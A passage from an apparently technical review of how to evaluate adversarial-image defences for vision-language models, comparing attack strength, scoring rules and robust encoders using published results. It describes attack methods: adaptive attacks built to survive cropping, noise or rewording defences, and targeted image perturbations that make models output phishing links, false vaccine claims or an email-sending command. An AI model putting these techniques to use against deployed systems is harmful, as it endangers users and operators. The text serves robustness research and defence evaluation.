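Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama could be considered more robust than LLaVA in their set-up, because its largest drop was 10.4 points (at 4/255) and LLaVA's was 36.0. But Llama started at 42.8%, so it couldn't lose more than 42.8 points. As a share of starting accuracy, Llama lost more than LLaVA at 2/255, 8/255 and 16/255, the smaller budgets in the table. It lost less only at 128/255 and 255/255, where the changes are no longer subtle. At 255/255 the attacker can replace the photograph with any other image, so a right answer has to come from guessing or a weak attack.

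Llama's low starting accuracy probably came from a fault in the set-up. This and the lenient scoring could both have hidden some of the damage. Llama's accuracy rose from 33.0% to 37.4% as the attack budget grew from 8/255 to 128/255. The best possible attack can't get weaker with a larger budget, because every change that fits the smaller budget also fits the larger one. The attack used here therefore missed damaging changes within its budget.

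In this experiment, the attack lowered both models' accuracy, and LLaVA gave more right answers than Llama at every budget. These results can't show which model is more robust, and they give no reason to prefer a model with low clean accuracy.

### Answers that are partly right

VQAv2 scores range from 0 to 1, so an evaluator counting successes has to decide which answers are correct, both when choosing the questions and when judging the attack. Yin and colleagues included a question only if the model gave the answer with the highest VQA score. They counted the attack as a success only if the new answer was outside the set of correct answers. In the earlier example of the bus that six annotators called "red" and two called "maroon", the question would be included only if the model answered "red". An attack that changed the answer to "maroon" would not count as a success, assuming that the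 set includes every answer the annotators gave.

In an invented example, a model scores 1 on each of 100 questions before the attack. After the attack, 50 answers still score 1, 20 score 0.6, 10 score 0.3 and 20 score 0. If any loss of credit counts as success, the attack success rate is 50%. If the score has to fall below 0.5, the rate is 30%, and if it has to reach zero, 20%. The average score falls from 100% to 65%, a drop of 35 percentage points, which matches none of these rates.

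Robust accuracy needs no threshold because it averages the scores. Evaluators who also want a success rate should fix the threshold before running the attack, and report the rate at a second threshold to show how much the choice matters. The threshold can still affect robust accuracy if the attack stops as soon as it succeeds. An attack that stops at "maroon" leaves the model with a score of 0.6, when a few more steps might have produced "blue" and a score of zero. The attack should therefore continue until the score is zero or it has used all its steps.

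### When no attack succeeds

In Schlarmann and colleagues' targeted test, none of the 150 attempts succeeded against LLaVA with either of the two most strongly trained encoders. The usual formula for the margin of error gives zero here, which is wrong, because an attack that works occasionally can easily fail 150 times in a row. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of no successes in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

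$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 150 attempts, the limit is about 2%. To lower it to 0.1%, the evaluator would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

The 150 attempts were not fully independent, since they used only six target sentences with 25 images for each. If success depended entirely on the image, and the same 25 images were used for every sentence, there would effectively be only 25 trials and the limit would be 11%. If it depended entirely on the sentence, there would be six trials and the limit would be 39%. The truth is probably between these two cases, so a test with many different targets and images is more informative than one that repeats a few.

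Small numbers of successes are also weak evidence of which of two defences is better. Suppose an attack succeeds in none of 150 attempts against one defence and in three of 150 against another. If the two defences were equally good, all three successes would still be against the same one about a quarter of the time.

The limit also applies only to the attack the evaluator ran. Schlarmann and Hein's targeted attack failed on all 100 photographs with ten rounds, which would put the limit at 3%, but it usually succeeded with 5,000 rounds.

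## Checking that the attack was strong enough

A low success rate can mean that the defence works or that the attack is weak. An attack searches for a damaging change, and it will miss changes that exist if it stops too early, aims for a poorly chosen answer or doesn't account for the defence. Evaluators therefore have to test the attack as well as the defence. The easiest test is to run the attack on the undefended model first.

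### Steps, step size and the choice of answer

The number of attack steps alone can decide the result. Schlarmann and Hein attacked OpenFlamingo with APGD, a version of the step-and-clip method that adjusts its step size as it goes. They ran the same attack for different numbers of steps, using 100 photographs at ε = 1/255. The last column gives the CIDEr caption score, which falls as the untargeted attack gets stronger.

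| Steps | Targeted success (%) | CIDEr after untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73.9 |
| 10 | 0 | 38.6 |
| 100 | 12 | 19.4 |
| 500 | 56 | 15.7 |
| 1,000 | 69 | 11.3 |
| 5,000 | 83 | 7.5 |

Both measures were still changing between 1,000 and 5,000 steps, so a longer attack might do better than 83%. The untargeted attack had less room to improve, since human captions shuffled at random among the photographs score about 3. A sensible check is to keep doubling the number of steps until the result stops changing.

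An attack can need far more steps for one target caption than for another. With 500 steps at ε = 1/255, Schlarmann and Hein made the model output "Please reset your password" on about 52% of images, but a longer sentence about vaccine side effects on only 4%. At 4/255, the rates were 100% and 84%. They used 500 steps because their computing budget allowed no more, and they expected more steps to work better. They also found that halving APGD's usual initial step size made the attack stronger, so settings that suit image classifiers may not suit vision-language models.

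An untargeted attacker also has to choose which right answer to make improbable. On VizWiz, one of the ten annotators often writes "unanswerable" while others answer the question. Making "unanswerable" less likely may not change the output of a model that would have given a real answer, so Schlarmann and Hein avoided that label unless more than half of the annotators had used it. VQAv2 has a similar problem, since in the bus example an attack on "red" alone may produce "maroon", which still earns partial credit.

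Malik and colleagues measured how much such choices matter on LLaVA-1.5 with its ordinary encoder. Their simpler attack ran APGD for 100 steps against one right answer, using half-precision numbers, which are faster to compute with but less exact. Their ensemble attack ran APGD against several right answers, then used more exact numbers to attack the surviving questions again.

| Accuracy of undefended LLaVA-1.5 (%) | Clean | Single attack, 4/255 | Single attack, 8/255 | Ensemble, 8/255 |
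|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 75.5 | 28.4 | 26.3 | 0 |
| OK-VQA | 56.3 | 11.7 | 8.1 | 0 |
| TextVQA | 42.9 | 6.2 | 6.5 | 0 |
| VizWiz | 43.6 | 9.8 | 8.9 | 0 |

At 8/255, an undefended model keeps about a third of its VQAv2 accuracy under the single attack but none under the ensemble.

A weak attack can also hide a real improvement, so evaluators can't assume that it ranks defences correctly. In the same study, a LLaVA model whose encoder was trained only on attacked ImageNet photographs scored 25.7% on VQAv2 under the single attack, slightly below the ordinary model's 26.3%. Under the ensemble, it scored 13.2%, while the ordinary model scored zero.

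Some defences lose most of their apparent benefit when the attack improves. Bhagwatkar and colleagues had reported, using the single attack, that changing the prompt made models more robust. Malik and colleagues retested four such changes under the ensemble. Two added a warning that the image might be, or certainly was, altered, and two put random characters or random sentences before the prompt. On captioning tasks, these changes made the ordinary LLaVA only marginally more robust.

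### How earlier defences failed

More steps don't help much if the attack isn't adapted to the defence. For example, with the defence that rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16, a very small change to a pixel almost never changes the rounded value. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives the attacker no direction to follow, though the model may be as fragile as before. An adaptive attacker can calculate the gradient as if there were no rounding, then test the resulting image on the model with rounding in place.

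Many published defences for image classifiers looked strong only because they were tested with weak attacks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on making gradients useless to the attacker. Their adaptive attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. By 2020 developers usually included adaptive attacks in their own tests, but these were often too weak. That year, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen more defences whose original papers had tried to test against adaptive attacks.

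Weak tests also made defences for language models look stronger than they were. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model reads. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original tests had typically used fixed lists of known attacks, or weak automatic searches that were not designed for the defence. Several test-time defences for vision-language models also reword or filter text, so there is little reason to expect them to be safer.

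An attacker doesn't need the model's weights to be adaptive. In *VALD*, a defence for image captioning, Kadvil, Fares and Tal (2026) compared several ways of altering an image before the model sees it. They scored each caption by how close its meaning was to that of a human-written caption. LLaVA scored 0.722 on clean images. One attack cut its score to 0.268 without a defence, and random cropping restored it to 0.716. A second attack, M-Attack, didn't use the target model's weights but included cropping in its calculations. Against M-Attack, LLaVA scored 0.359 with cropping and 0.360 without a defence.

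Blurring the image worked against M-Attack, with a score of 0.707, but this is weak evidence for blurring because M-Attack was built to survive cropping. Kadvil and colleagues' defence mixes cropping, blurring, compression and masked pixels, and scored 0.673. An attacker who expected all four might do better against this defence.

### Signs of a weak attack

If robust accuracy hardly falls as the budget grows, the attack may be too weak. A larger budget can only make the best possible attack stronger, and on an undefended model that attack should soon bring accuracy close to zero. In Malik and colleagues' results, doubling the single attack's budget lowered VQAv2 accuracy by only two points and slightly raised TextVQA accuracy. Running the ensemble then confirmed that the single attack had missed many successful attacks.

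Very large budgets allow a stricter version of this check. At 128/255, an attacker can turn every photograph into the same grey image, since no pixel value is more than 128 steps from the middle. A model's score under the best attack therefore can't be higher than its score on grey images. In Fox and colleagues' test, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA still scored 67.4% at this budget. Unless their lenient scoring would give it at least that much on grey images too, the attack was weaker than simply replacing every photograph with grey.

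A second sign of a weak attack is that an undefended model survives it. Schlarmann and colleagues brought the VQAv2 accuracy of undefended LLaVA-1.5 to zero at 4/255, and Malik and colleagues did so at 8/255. If an evaluator's attack leaves the same model with 40% accuracy at those budgets, the attack is too weak to test a defence.

The evaluator should also be suspicious if an adaptive attack does no better than a plain one. An attacker who knows about the defence can still run the plain attack, so the best adaptive attack is at least as strong. When the measured results are equal, the defence may have nothing to exploit, or the adaptive attack may be badly built. Testing the adaptive attack on a weakened version of the defence, such as one that takes a single vote instead of five, can help show which. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the full defence is only weak evidence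 that the defence works.

### PDA under plain and adaptive attacks

PDA, which Xu and colleagues published in April 2026, is a useful case because they tested it in more ways than most defences are tested. It rewords and splits the question without changing the photograph. For example, their instructions split "Is this rice noodle soup?" into questions about whether thin strands are visible, what texture and colour the noodles have, and whether there is broth. They hope that an attack made for the original question will not spoil the answers to all the others.

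The white-box attack was PGD, the basic step-and-clip method. At a budget of 2/255, the smaller LLaVA's VQAv2 accuracy fell from 86.2% to 44.5% without a defence, and from 87.1% to 75.4% with PDA. Xu and colleagues then repeated the test with larger budgets and with attacks designed for PDA.

| Attack | No defence (%) | PDA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 2/255 | 45 | 75 |
| PGD, 4/255 | 42 | 74 |
| PGD, 6/255 | 40 | 74 |
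| PGD, 8/255 | 39 | 72 |
| Adaptive, averaged over rewordings | 41 | 72 |
| Adaptive, averaged over splits | 40 | 70 |
| Adaptive, averaged over both | 42 | 74 |

The adaptive attacks use a method called expectation over transformation. PDA's rewordings and splits vary from run to run, so an attack on one version may fail on the next. The attacker therefore looks for a change $\delta$ that does damage on average:

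$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{p,d}\Big[L\big(f_{\text{PDA}}(x+\delta;\,p,d),\,y\big)\Big],$$

where $p$ is a set of rewordings, $d$ is a way of splitting them, and $L$ is large when the right answer $y$ is improbable. In practice the attacker estimates the average from a few random samples at each step.

This table shows all the warning signs. Quadrupling the budget lowered the undefended model's accuracy by only 6 points and PDA's by only 3. The undefended model kept just over half of its accuracy at 2/255, whereas Schlarmann and colleagues' attack had left LLaVA with 2.9%. The attack that allowed for both rewordings and splits was weaker than the attacks that allowed for only one of them, and only a point stronger than plain PGD.

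All three adaptive attacks also beat plain PGD against the undefended model, by 3 to 5 points. That model doesn't reword anything, so there is no obvious reason why designing an attack for PDA would help against it. PDA itself lost 1 to 5 points. The adaptive attacks therefore seem to have been slightly stronger in general, without exploiting anything particular to PDA. Differences this small could also be due to chance if the figures come from about 500 questions.

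A good adaptive attack on PDA would be hard to build because the defence passes written answers to a text-only model and then takes a vote, and neither step has a usable gradient. Attackers need a differentiable substitute for these steps, and the attack's success depends on how good that substitute is. Xu and colleagues describe the averaging but not the substitute. A natural alternative is an attack like QAVA, which uses unrelated questions to disturb the model's reading of the image. PDA puts all its questions to the same model with the same altered photograph, so such an attack could harm many of the answers at once.

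Even with the existing attacks, a stricter calculation would give PDA a lower robust accuracy. Xu and colleagues report each attack separately, but a real attacker can try them all and keep whichever works. PDA answered 87.1% of questions correctly on clean images, and the four attacks at the top and bottom of the table reduced this by about 12, 15, 17 and 13 points. The combined robust accuracy would be about 70% if the attacks caused errors on the same questions, and about 30% if they caused errors on entirely different ones. Evaluators can find the actual figure by counting a question as right only if the model answers it correctly under every attack.

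### Explaining the 44.5%

The undefended LLaVA's 44.5% and Schlarmann and colleagues' 2.9% are for the same model at the same attack budget. Scoring explains a little of the difference. Xu and colleagues' clean accuracy of 86.2% suggests that they gave full marks where the official rule gives partial credit. The lowest partial score is 0.3, so an average of 2.9% means that at most 2.9/0.3 = 9.7% of answers matched any annotator, and giving every match full marks would raise the average to no more than that. A looser rule that also accepted partial matches could raise it further, but could not explain most of the remaining gap of about 35 points.

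The attack is the more likely cause. Malik and colleagues' ensemble, modelled on Schlarmann and colleagues' attack, brought LLaVA's accuracy from 26.3% to zero. Xu and colleagues describe their attack only as PGD and do not state how many steps it took. If it took few steps and aimed at one answer per question, it would leave even more accuracy than Malik and colleagues' single attack did. Nobody has run both attacks on the same questions with the same scoring script, so it is unknown exactly how much each difference contributes.

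Other models in Xu and colleagues' study held up even better against the attack. Ovis2 kept 88.0% accuracy under attack without any defence, and between 87.4% and 89.8% with three versions of PDA. A test can't show whether a defence works if the attack barely affects the undefended model.

Very simple defences also did well against this attack. Compressing the image as a JPEG raised accuracy under attack from 45% to 68%, and making random changes to the image raised it to 70%, not far below PDA's 75%. JPEG compression discards fine detail, so many of the attacker's changes must have been fine enough for it to remove. An attacker who expected compression could look for changes that survive it.

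Some of PDA's resistance may come from guessing. The text-only model never sees the photograph, so altering the photograph can't affect what it knows about the world. Its instructions encourage it to draw inferences from the replies and not to rely too much on any one of them. If it can often guess the answer from the question, no attack will reduce that part of its accuracy, just as no attack reduces the accuracy of a program that always answers "yes". Running PDA on grey images would measure how much of its accuracy comes from guessing.

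PDA could still help against attackers who put in little effort. It improved accuracy in every white-box test on LLaVA, usually by about 30 points, while a vote over ten reworded questions, without splitting them, left the smaller LLaVA at 45.2%. But PDA's 75.4% under the attack tested at 2/255 is only an upper limit on its accuracy under the best attack of that size, which could be far lower. The same weakness affects the study's comparison with robust encoders, which scored 68.9% and 70.3% under the attack tested, a little less than PDA.

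### Attacked scores for commercial models

Xu and colleagues also tested PDA on three commercial models, whose weights they did not have. They made altered images with LLaVA and used them as inputs to the commercial models. On VQAv2, PDA raised accuracy from 81% to 90% for GPT-5, from 82% to 88% for Claude and from 76% to 86% for Gemini.

The study gives no clean accuracies for these models in its main results or appendix, so these gains may not show robustness. The attacked images may have hardly affected GPT-5, which might also score 81% on the clean photographs. PDA could then have raised GPT-5's score by improving its answers in general, or by putting them in a form that VQAv2 accepts. The instructions for PDA's last step limit the answer to a number, "yes" or "no", or a phrase of a few words without articles, which suits the scoring program very well.

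With clean scores, an evaluator could subtract the general gain. If $A$ is clean accuracy and $R$ is accuracy under attack, the gain that appears only under attack is

$$(R_{\text{PDA}}-R_{\text{none}})-(A_{\text{PDA}}-A_{\text{none}}).$$

On VQAv2, PDA raised the smaller LLaVA's attacked accuracy by 30.9 points and its clean accuracy by 0.9, so almost the whole gain (30.0 points) depends on the attack. On ImageNet-D, a set of computer-generated pictures for testing object recognition, PDA raised LLaVA's attacked accuracy by 32.2 points and its clean accuracy by 13.3, so only 18.9 points depend on the attack. A general gain of 6 to 10 points could explain all of the commercial results. Testing the three models on the clean photographs, with and without PDA, would show whether PDA gives them such a gain.

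PDA also helped less against other attacks made without the target's weights. Three of these left undefended accuracy on VQAv2 between 75% and 79%, and PDA raised it by 2 to 4 points. Such attacks are usually weaker, so there was less lost accuracy to recover. But if the model tested was the smaller LLaVA, PDA recovered less than half of the loss, compared with about three quarters under PGD. That would be consistent with PDA working best against attacks made for one exact question.

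### Random changes to the image

Malik and colleagues also measured how well random noise, a simpler test-time defence, protects LLaVA. In their main setting, the attacker has the model's weights and gradients but does not know what the user does to the image afterwards. They call this black-box, although most researchers would reserve that term for an attacker without the weights. Under their ensemble attack, noise raised the ordinary model's accuracy from near zero to about the level of models with robust encoders, and it reduced accuracy on clean images only a little.

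Malik and colleagues also tried an attacker who expects noise and averages the attack over many noisy copies of the image, with a range of noise that covered what the defence used. The defence still helped substantially. But they state that the gains do not extend to fully white-box adaptive attackers, and they recommend noise only as a practical defence against attackers who know less.

This supports using noise against altered images that someone made for the ordinary model and posted online, because their maker had no reason to allow for noise. It doesn't support relying on noise in a public product, where attackers can study the defence and design attacks that allow for it, as M-Attack allows for cropping.

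Each noisy copy in such a test gives a slightly different gradient, and the random error in the average gradient shrinks with the square root of the number of copies. Going from 4 copies to 100 makes the error five times smaller, but each step takes 25 times as long. An evaluator who uses too few copies may mistake a noisy gradient for a strong defence, so the number of copies needs the same check as the number of steps, which is to increase it until accuracy stops falling.

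### Running time

Test-time defences also take time on every image, including clean ones. Xu and colleagues timed PDA with the larger LLaVA on ImageNet-D. The table lists these times beside the smaller LLaVA's accuracy on attacked VQAv2 images, so it shows only roughly how much the extra time improves accuracy.

| Version | Seconds per image | Attacked VQAv2 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4.5 | 47.2 |
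| Five rewordings and a vote | 5.5 | 58.4 |
| Five reasoned answers, one final judgement | 6.0 | 61.2 |
| Five reasoned answers, each judged, then a vote | 10.5 | 65.2 |
| Full PDA | 15.5 | 75.4 |

(The full version's accuracy comes from the main comparison, where the undefended model scored 44.5%.)

Answering with the full defence takes more than three times as long as answering without a defence, and waiting time may understate the computation. Five answers at 4.5 seconds each would take over 22 seconds, so the versions with five rewordings must do some of the work in parallel or write much shorter answers. Evaluators should also report the number of model calls, because a service pays for all of them.

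A defence can save time by running its slow steps only on suspicious images. Kadvil and colleagues first compare an image's features with those of ten lightly altered copies. With this check, LLaVA takes 1.9 seconds per image, compared with 1.8 without a defence. If the features differ too much, the model captions every copy and a language model combines the captions, which takes up to 22.9 seconds in total. About 5% of clean images fail the first check, so clean images take about 3 seconds on average. But an attacker who sends only altered images can make the service take about twelve times as long on each one, even if the final captions are right.

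Slow defences also take a long time to test properly. If every attack step ran the full version of PDA once, 100 steps would take about 26 minutes per image, and 500 images would take nine days, even without averaging over rewordings. Evaluators with limited computing time will be tempted to use fewer steps or fewer images. An attacker altering a single photograph needs only 26 minutes for 100 steps, and can run thousands if they help.

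## Reading the two figures together: robust image encoders in LLaVA

Schlarmann and colleagues' 2024 study is worth working through in full because it reports clean accuracy, accuracy under a strong untargeted attack and the success rate of a targeted attack for the same models. Researchers have since trained better encoders but still compare them with the methods in this study.

### One model with five encoders

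Schlarmann and colleagues took the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and replaced its image encoder, leaving the projector and language model unchanged. Besides CLIP's original encoder, they tested four robust ones they had trained with TeCoA or FARE on images attacked at 2/255 or 4/255. The number after each name below is the attack budget used in training, so FARE-4 is the encoder trained with FARE at 4/255. Training each robust encoder took two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

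They measured clean accuracy on all available VQAv2 questions and accuracy under attack on 500. The untargeted attack had four stages:

1. Run APGD for 100 steps in half precision against one of the annotators' answers, and repeat this for each of the five most common answers.
2. After each run, set aside the questions on which the model already scores zero.
3. Attack the remaining questions again in single precision, which is more exact, starting from the altered image that had done the most damage.
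4. If a question still survives, try to force the answer "Maybe", and then the answer "Word". Few annotators are likely to have given either.

Setting the easy questions aside saves a lot of time. On OpenFlamingo, this attack took 40 minutes on average, while Schlarmann and Hein's earlier attack took over five hours. This attack was also stronger. On 200 VQAv2 questions at 2/255, it lowered accuracy with FARE-4 to 26.3%, compared with 38.0% under the earlier attack. With the original encoder, accuracy was 4.6% under this attack and 6.9% under the earlier one. Using the earlier attack would therefore have overstated the gain from FARE-4 by about 9 points.

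The table below shows the LLaVA results on VQAv2. The last column comes from the separate test with six target sentences, in which the attack ran for 10,000 steps on each image.

| Encoder | Clean (%) | 2/255 (%) | 4/255 (%) | Utility loss (points) | Targeted success, 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (original) | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 | | 100 |
| TeCoA-2 | 66.9 | 33.8 | 21.8 | 7.6 | 3.3 |
| FARE-2 | 71.7 | 34.9 | 23.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
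| TeCoA-4 | 63.2 | 41.0 | 31.7 | 11.3 | 0 |
| FARE-4 | 68.3 | 40.7 | 30.5 | 6.2 | 0 |

The clean scores have very little sampling error, but the scores under attack have a margin of error of about 4 points because they come from only 500 questions.

Using a larger language model hardly changes the utility losses. With the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, they are 7.6, 2.9, 11.4 and 6.4 points, in the same order as in the table. This suggests the loss depends mostly on the encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues also measured how far each robust encoder moved the features of clean ImageNet photographs from their original values. The average squared distance was 33 for FARE-2, 48 for FARE-4, 237 for TeCoA-2 and 293 for TeCoA-4, the same order as the utility losses. But TeCoA-2's squared distance was about five times FARE-4's, while its utility loss was only 1.4 points larger, so this distance is a poor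 guide to the size of the loss.

### How each figure misleads when read alone

Choosing an encoder by clean accuracy alone would mean choosing the original, with which LLaVA gets no answers right under attack at 4/255. TeCoA-4 has the highest accuracy under attack, but it leads FARE-4 by 0.3 points at one budget and 1.2 at the other, which could easily be due to chance, and its clean accuracy is 5.1 points lower than FARE-4's.

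Targeted success rates don't distinguish TeCoA-4 from FARE-4 either, since both are 0% at 4/255. At 2/255, the attack failed on all 150 attempts against each of the four robust encoders, even though their clean accuracies range from 63.2% to 71.7%.

A failed targeted attack can still cause a wrong answer. In one example, Schlarmann and colleagues altered a photograph of a yellow train to make LLaVA write "Sell your stocks. Financial markets are crashing." With TeCoA-4, LLaVA did not write the target text, but it mistook the train for a yellow bus parked at a gas station. With FARE-4, it wrote that a yellow train was parked on the tracks.

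The tie at 0% may also depend on how long the attack runs. In *SLADE*, a paper on another robust encoder, Hossain and Imteaj tried two other target sentences on ten images each at 4/255. The attack never succeeded against TeCoA-4 or FARE-4 with 1,000 steps, but with 20,000 steps it succeeded in three of 20 attempts against TeCoA-4 and none against FARE-4. Twenty attempts are too few to show that FARE-4 is better, but they show that a longer attack can break TeCoA-4. The longer attack also lowered the CIDEr score of FARE-4's captions from 88.4 to 82.7.

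Dividing the fall in accuracy by the clean accuracy can rank the models wrongly, as it did with the two invented defences tested on 1,000 questions. LLaVA gives more right answers with FARE-2 than with TeCoA-2, both on clean images and on images attacked at 2/255. But it loses 51.3% of its clean accuracy with FARE-2 and 49.5% with TeCoA-2, so TeCoA-2 looks more robust by this measure.

### Dominance and trade-off curves

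One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both clean and robust accuracy and better on at least one. If only these two figures matter, there is no reason to choose the dominated model, however common attacks are. FARE-2 and FARE-4 both dominate TeCoA-2. FARE-2's lead under attack is small enough that it could be chance, but FARE-4's lead of 6.9 points at 2/255 and 8.7 at 4/255 is harder to attribute to chance.

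Among the other four encoders, higher clean accuracy always comes with lower robust accuracy, but the size of the trade-off varies a lot. At 4/255, moving from the original encoder to FARE-2 gains 8.2 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost. Moving from FARE-2 to FARE-4 gains 2.2 points for each point lost, and moving from FARE-4 to TeCoA-4 gains only 0.2.

The curve also gives a fairer way to compare training methods. Most of the difference between FARE-2 and TeCoA-4 comes from the training budget, so comparing only those two would wrongly suggest that FARE favours clean accuracy and TeCoA favours robustness. When the budgets match, FARE-2 and TeCoA-2 have similar robust accuracy, as do FARE-4 and TeCoA-4, and in both pairs FARE's clean accuracy is about 5 points higher. This pattern doesn't hold in OpenFlamingo at 4/255, where FARE-2 scored 0.8 points higher than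 TeCoA-2 on clean images but 3.3 points lower under attack.

Avoiding dominance is a low standard for a defence. When Malik and colleagues tried adversarial training on LLaVA with its ordinary encoder, VQAv2 accuracy fell from 75.5% to 49.0% on clean images and rose from 0% to 1.1% under their ensemble attack. The undefended model does not dominate this one, which is slightly more accurate under attack, but hardly anyone would give up 26.5 points of clean accuracy for that gain.

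A harder test is to compare FARE-2 with a random mixture of two other models. A service that answered a random 45% of questions with FARE-4 and the rest with the original encoder would have a clean accuracy of 71.7%, the same as FARE-2's, and a robust accuracy of about 14% at 4/255. FARE-2's robust accuracy is well above that, at 23.0%, so training at a smaller perturbation budget gives more robustness than mixing does for the same clean accuracy.

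### How many images must be attacked before a defence helps

Choosing a point on the curve requires an estimate of how common attacks are. If an attacker has altered a share $q$ of the images, a model with clean accuracy $A$ and robust accuracy $R$ answers a share $(1-q)A + qR$ of all questions correctly. Let $U$ be the utility loss and $G$ the gain in robust accuracy over the undefended model, both in percentage points. The defended and undefended models are equally accurate overall when

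$$q = \frac{U}{U+G}.$$

This is the break-even share of attacked images, below which the defence causes more errors than it prevents. For FARE-4 at 4/255 it is 6.2/(6.2 + 30.5), or about 17%, almost the same as in the invented ten-question example.

| Encoder | Break-even share at 2/255 (%) | Break-even share at 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FARE-2 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| FARE-4 | 14.1 | 16.9 |
| TeCoA-2 | 19.7 | 25.9 |
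| TeCoA-4 | 22.9 | 26.3 |

All of these shares compare a robust encoder with the original one, but a third encoder may be better than both. When 17% of images carry an attack at 4/255, FARE-4 and the original encoder are both about 62% accurate, while FARE-2 is 63.4% accurate. The same formula works for any two models on the curve, with $U$ and $G$ as the differences between them. FARE-4 becomes better than FARE-2 only when more than 31% of images are attacked, and TeCoA-4 becomes better than FARE-4 only above 81%. The 81% figure is very uncertain because it depends on a 1.2-point lead that may not exist.

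Sampling error matters less for FARE-4's own break-even share, which stays between 15% and 19% if robust accuracy is between 26.5% and 34.5%. The strength of the attack has a much larger effect. If a better attack reduced FARE-4's robust accuracy to 15%, the break-even share would rise to 29%. If robust accuracy fell to zero, the defence would never help.

The break-even share could also be lower than 17%, because the calculation assumes every attacker has FARE-4's weights and attacks it directly. Many altered images might instead target the ordinary LLaVA. If FARE-4 kept its full clean accuracy on those, it would gain 68.3 points and the break-even share would be 8.3%. The captioning tests with transferred images suggest that FARE-4 would come close to this, although nobody has reported the corresponding VQAv2 scores.

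Even 8% would be a high share of attacked images for an ordinary photo application. If all wrong answers are equally bad, most services would do better with the original encoder.

### Scores below the blind baseline

Under attack, the robust encoders all score below 43.0% at both budgets. Goyal and colleagues' question-only model reached that accuracy on the validation split without any images, so if an image is known to have been attacked, answering from the question alone would probably be more accurate. At 4/255, TeCoA-2 and FARE-2 score slightly below even the 24.0% of a program that always answers "yes".

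This is possible because the attack also works against answers the model could have guessed from the question. Some of the right answers in FARE-4's 30.5% may be guesses that the attack failed to change, so the figure doesn't show that LLaVA can still recognise 30% of what is in an attacked image.

The encoders can still be useful, because a service doesn't usually know which images are attacked, and FARE-4 scores 25 points higher than the question-only model on clean images. But the question-only model is also a possible defence, with 43.0% accuracy on both clean and attacked images. At 4/255, it does better than FARE-4 when attackers have altered more than 67% of the images. TeCoA-4 does better than FARE-4 only above 81%, so TeCoA-4 is never the best choice when the question-only model is available.

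These comparisons warrant caution because FARE-4 and TeCoA-4 score 40.7% and 41.0% at 2/255, within sampling error of the blind score, and because LLaVA's own score on grey images would be a better baseline than that of a question-only model from 2016. A service with a reliable detector could use blind answers only for the images it flags and keep LLaVA's normal accuracy on the rest.

A small utility loss can also look larger when compared with a model's lead over the blind (question-only) baseline. With FARE-4, OpenFlamingo loses only 2.4 points, while LLaVA loses 6.2. But OpenFlamingo scores 48.5% with the original encoder, only 5.5 points above the baseline, so FARE-4 removes almost half of its lead. LLaVA starts 31.5 points above the baseline and loses about a fifth of its lead.

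### When a successful attack costs more than a wrong answer

The main argument for robust encoders is that some attacks do far more harm than an ordinary wrong answer. Schlarmann and colleagues' target sentences included a link to a website, a false claim about vaccines and a command that would make an assistant with email access send a message. The break-even calculation can account for this if the evaluator expresses the harm from one successful attack as a number of ordinary wrong answers, $C$.

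Let $p$ be the share of images that carry a targeted attack, $u$ the utility loss as a fraction, and $S_f$ and $S_g$ the attack's success rates against the undefended and defended models. The defence prevents $p(S_f-S_g)$ successes per image and adds $(1-p)u$ wrong answers, so it is worth using when

$$C > \frac{(1-p)\,u}{p\,(S_f-S_g)}.$$

Suppose one image in 1,000 carries an attack at 4/255, which always succeeds against the original encoder and never against FARE-4. In every 1,000 images, FARE-4 prevents one successful attack and causes about 62 extra wrong answers. It is worth using if a successful attack does more harm than 62 wrong answers. That is probably true of a fraudulent link that empties someone's bank account, but may not be true of a rude reply.

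| Encoder | Break-even cost, 1 attack in 100 images | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE-2 | 3 | 29 | 2,900 |
| FARE-4 | 6 | 62 | 6,200 |
| TeCoA-2 | 8 | 79 | 7,900 |
| TeCoA-4 | 11 | 113 | 11,300 |

The table measures harm in ordinary wrong answers. Nobody has good figures for how often attackers alter images in real use, so a table like this is more useful than a single recommendation. The operator of a service can choose the column closest to its situation and judge whether a successful attack would do more harm than the number of wrong answers shown.

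Targeted attacks succeed equally often against TeCoA-4 and FARE-4, but attacks must be almost twice as harmful for TeCoA-4 to be worth using. The level of harm that justifies FARE-2 is less than half the level that justifies FARE-4, even though 2% of attacks succeed against FARE-2. For every 1,000 images, replacing FARE-2 with FARE-4 would add 34 wrong answers and prevent 0.02 successful attacks, or about 1,700 more wrong answers for each successful attack prevented.

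That last comparison is rough, because the 2% is three successes in 150 attempts and the 0% is none, a difference that chance could produce. It also depends on the attack budget. If attackers stay at 2/255, where FARE-2 also blocked every attempt, FARE-4's extra accuracy loss would bring no benefit that the test could detect. Still, a 2% success rate is not much protection against a persistent attacker, who would have a 64% chance of at least one success after posting 50 altered images, if the attempts are independent.

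FARE-4's protection also weakens at larger budgets. Malik and colleagues repeated the targeted test with three target captions and 25 images, using a version of FARE-4 they had trained at a higher resolution. At 8/255, the attacks were again largely successful. If 80% of them succeeded (a figure chosen for illustration) and one image in 1,000 were attacked, a successful attack would have to be as harmful as about 310 wrong answers, up from 62, for FARE-4 to break even.

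### Robust encoders in 2026

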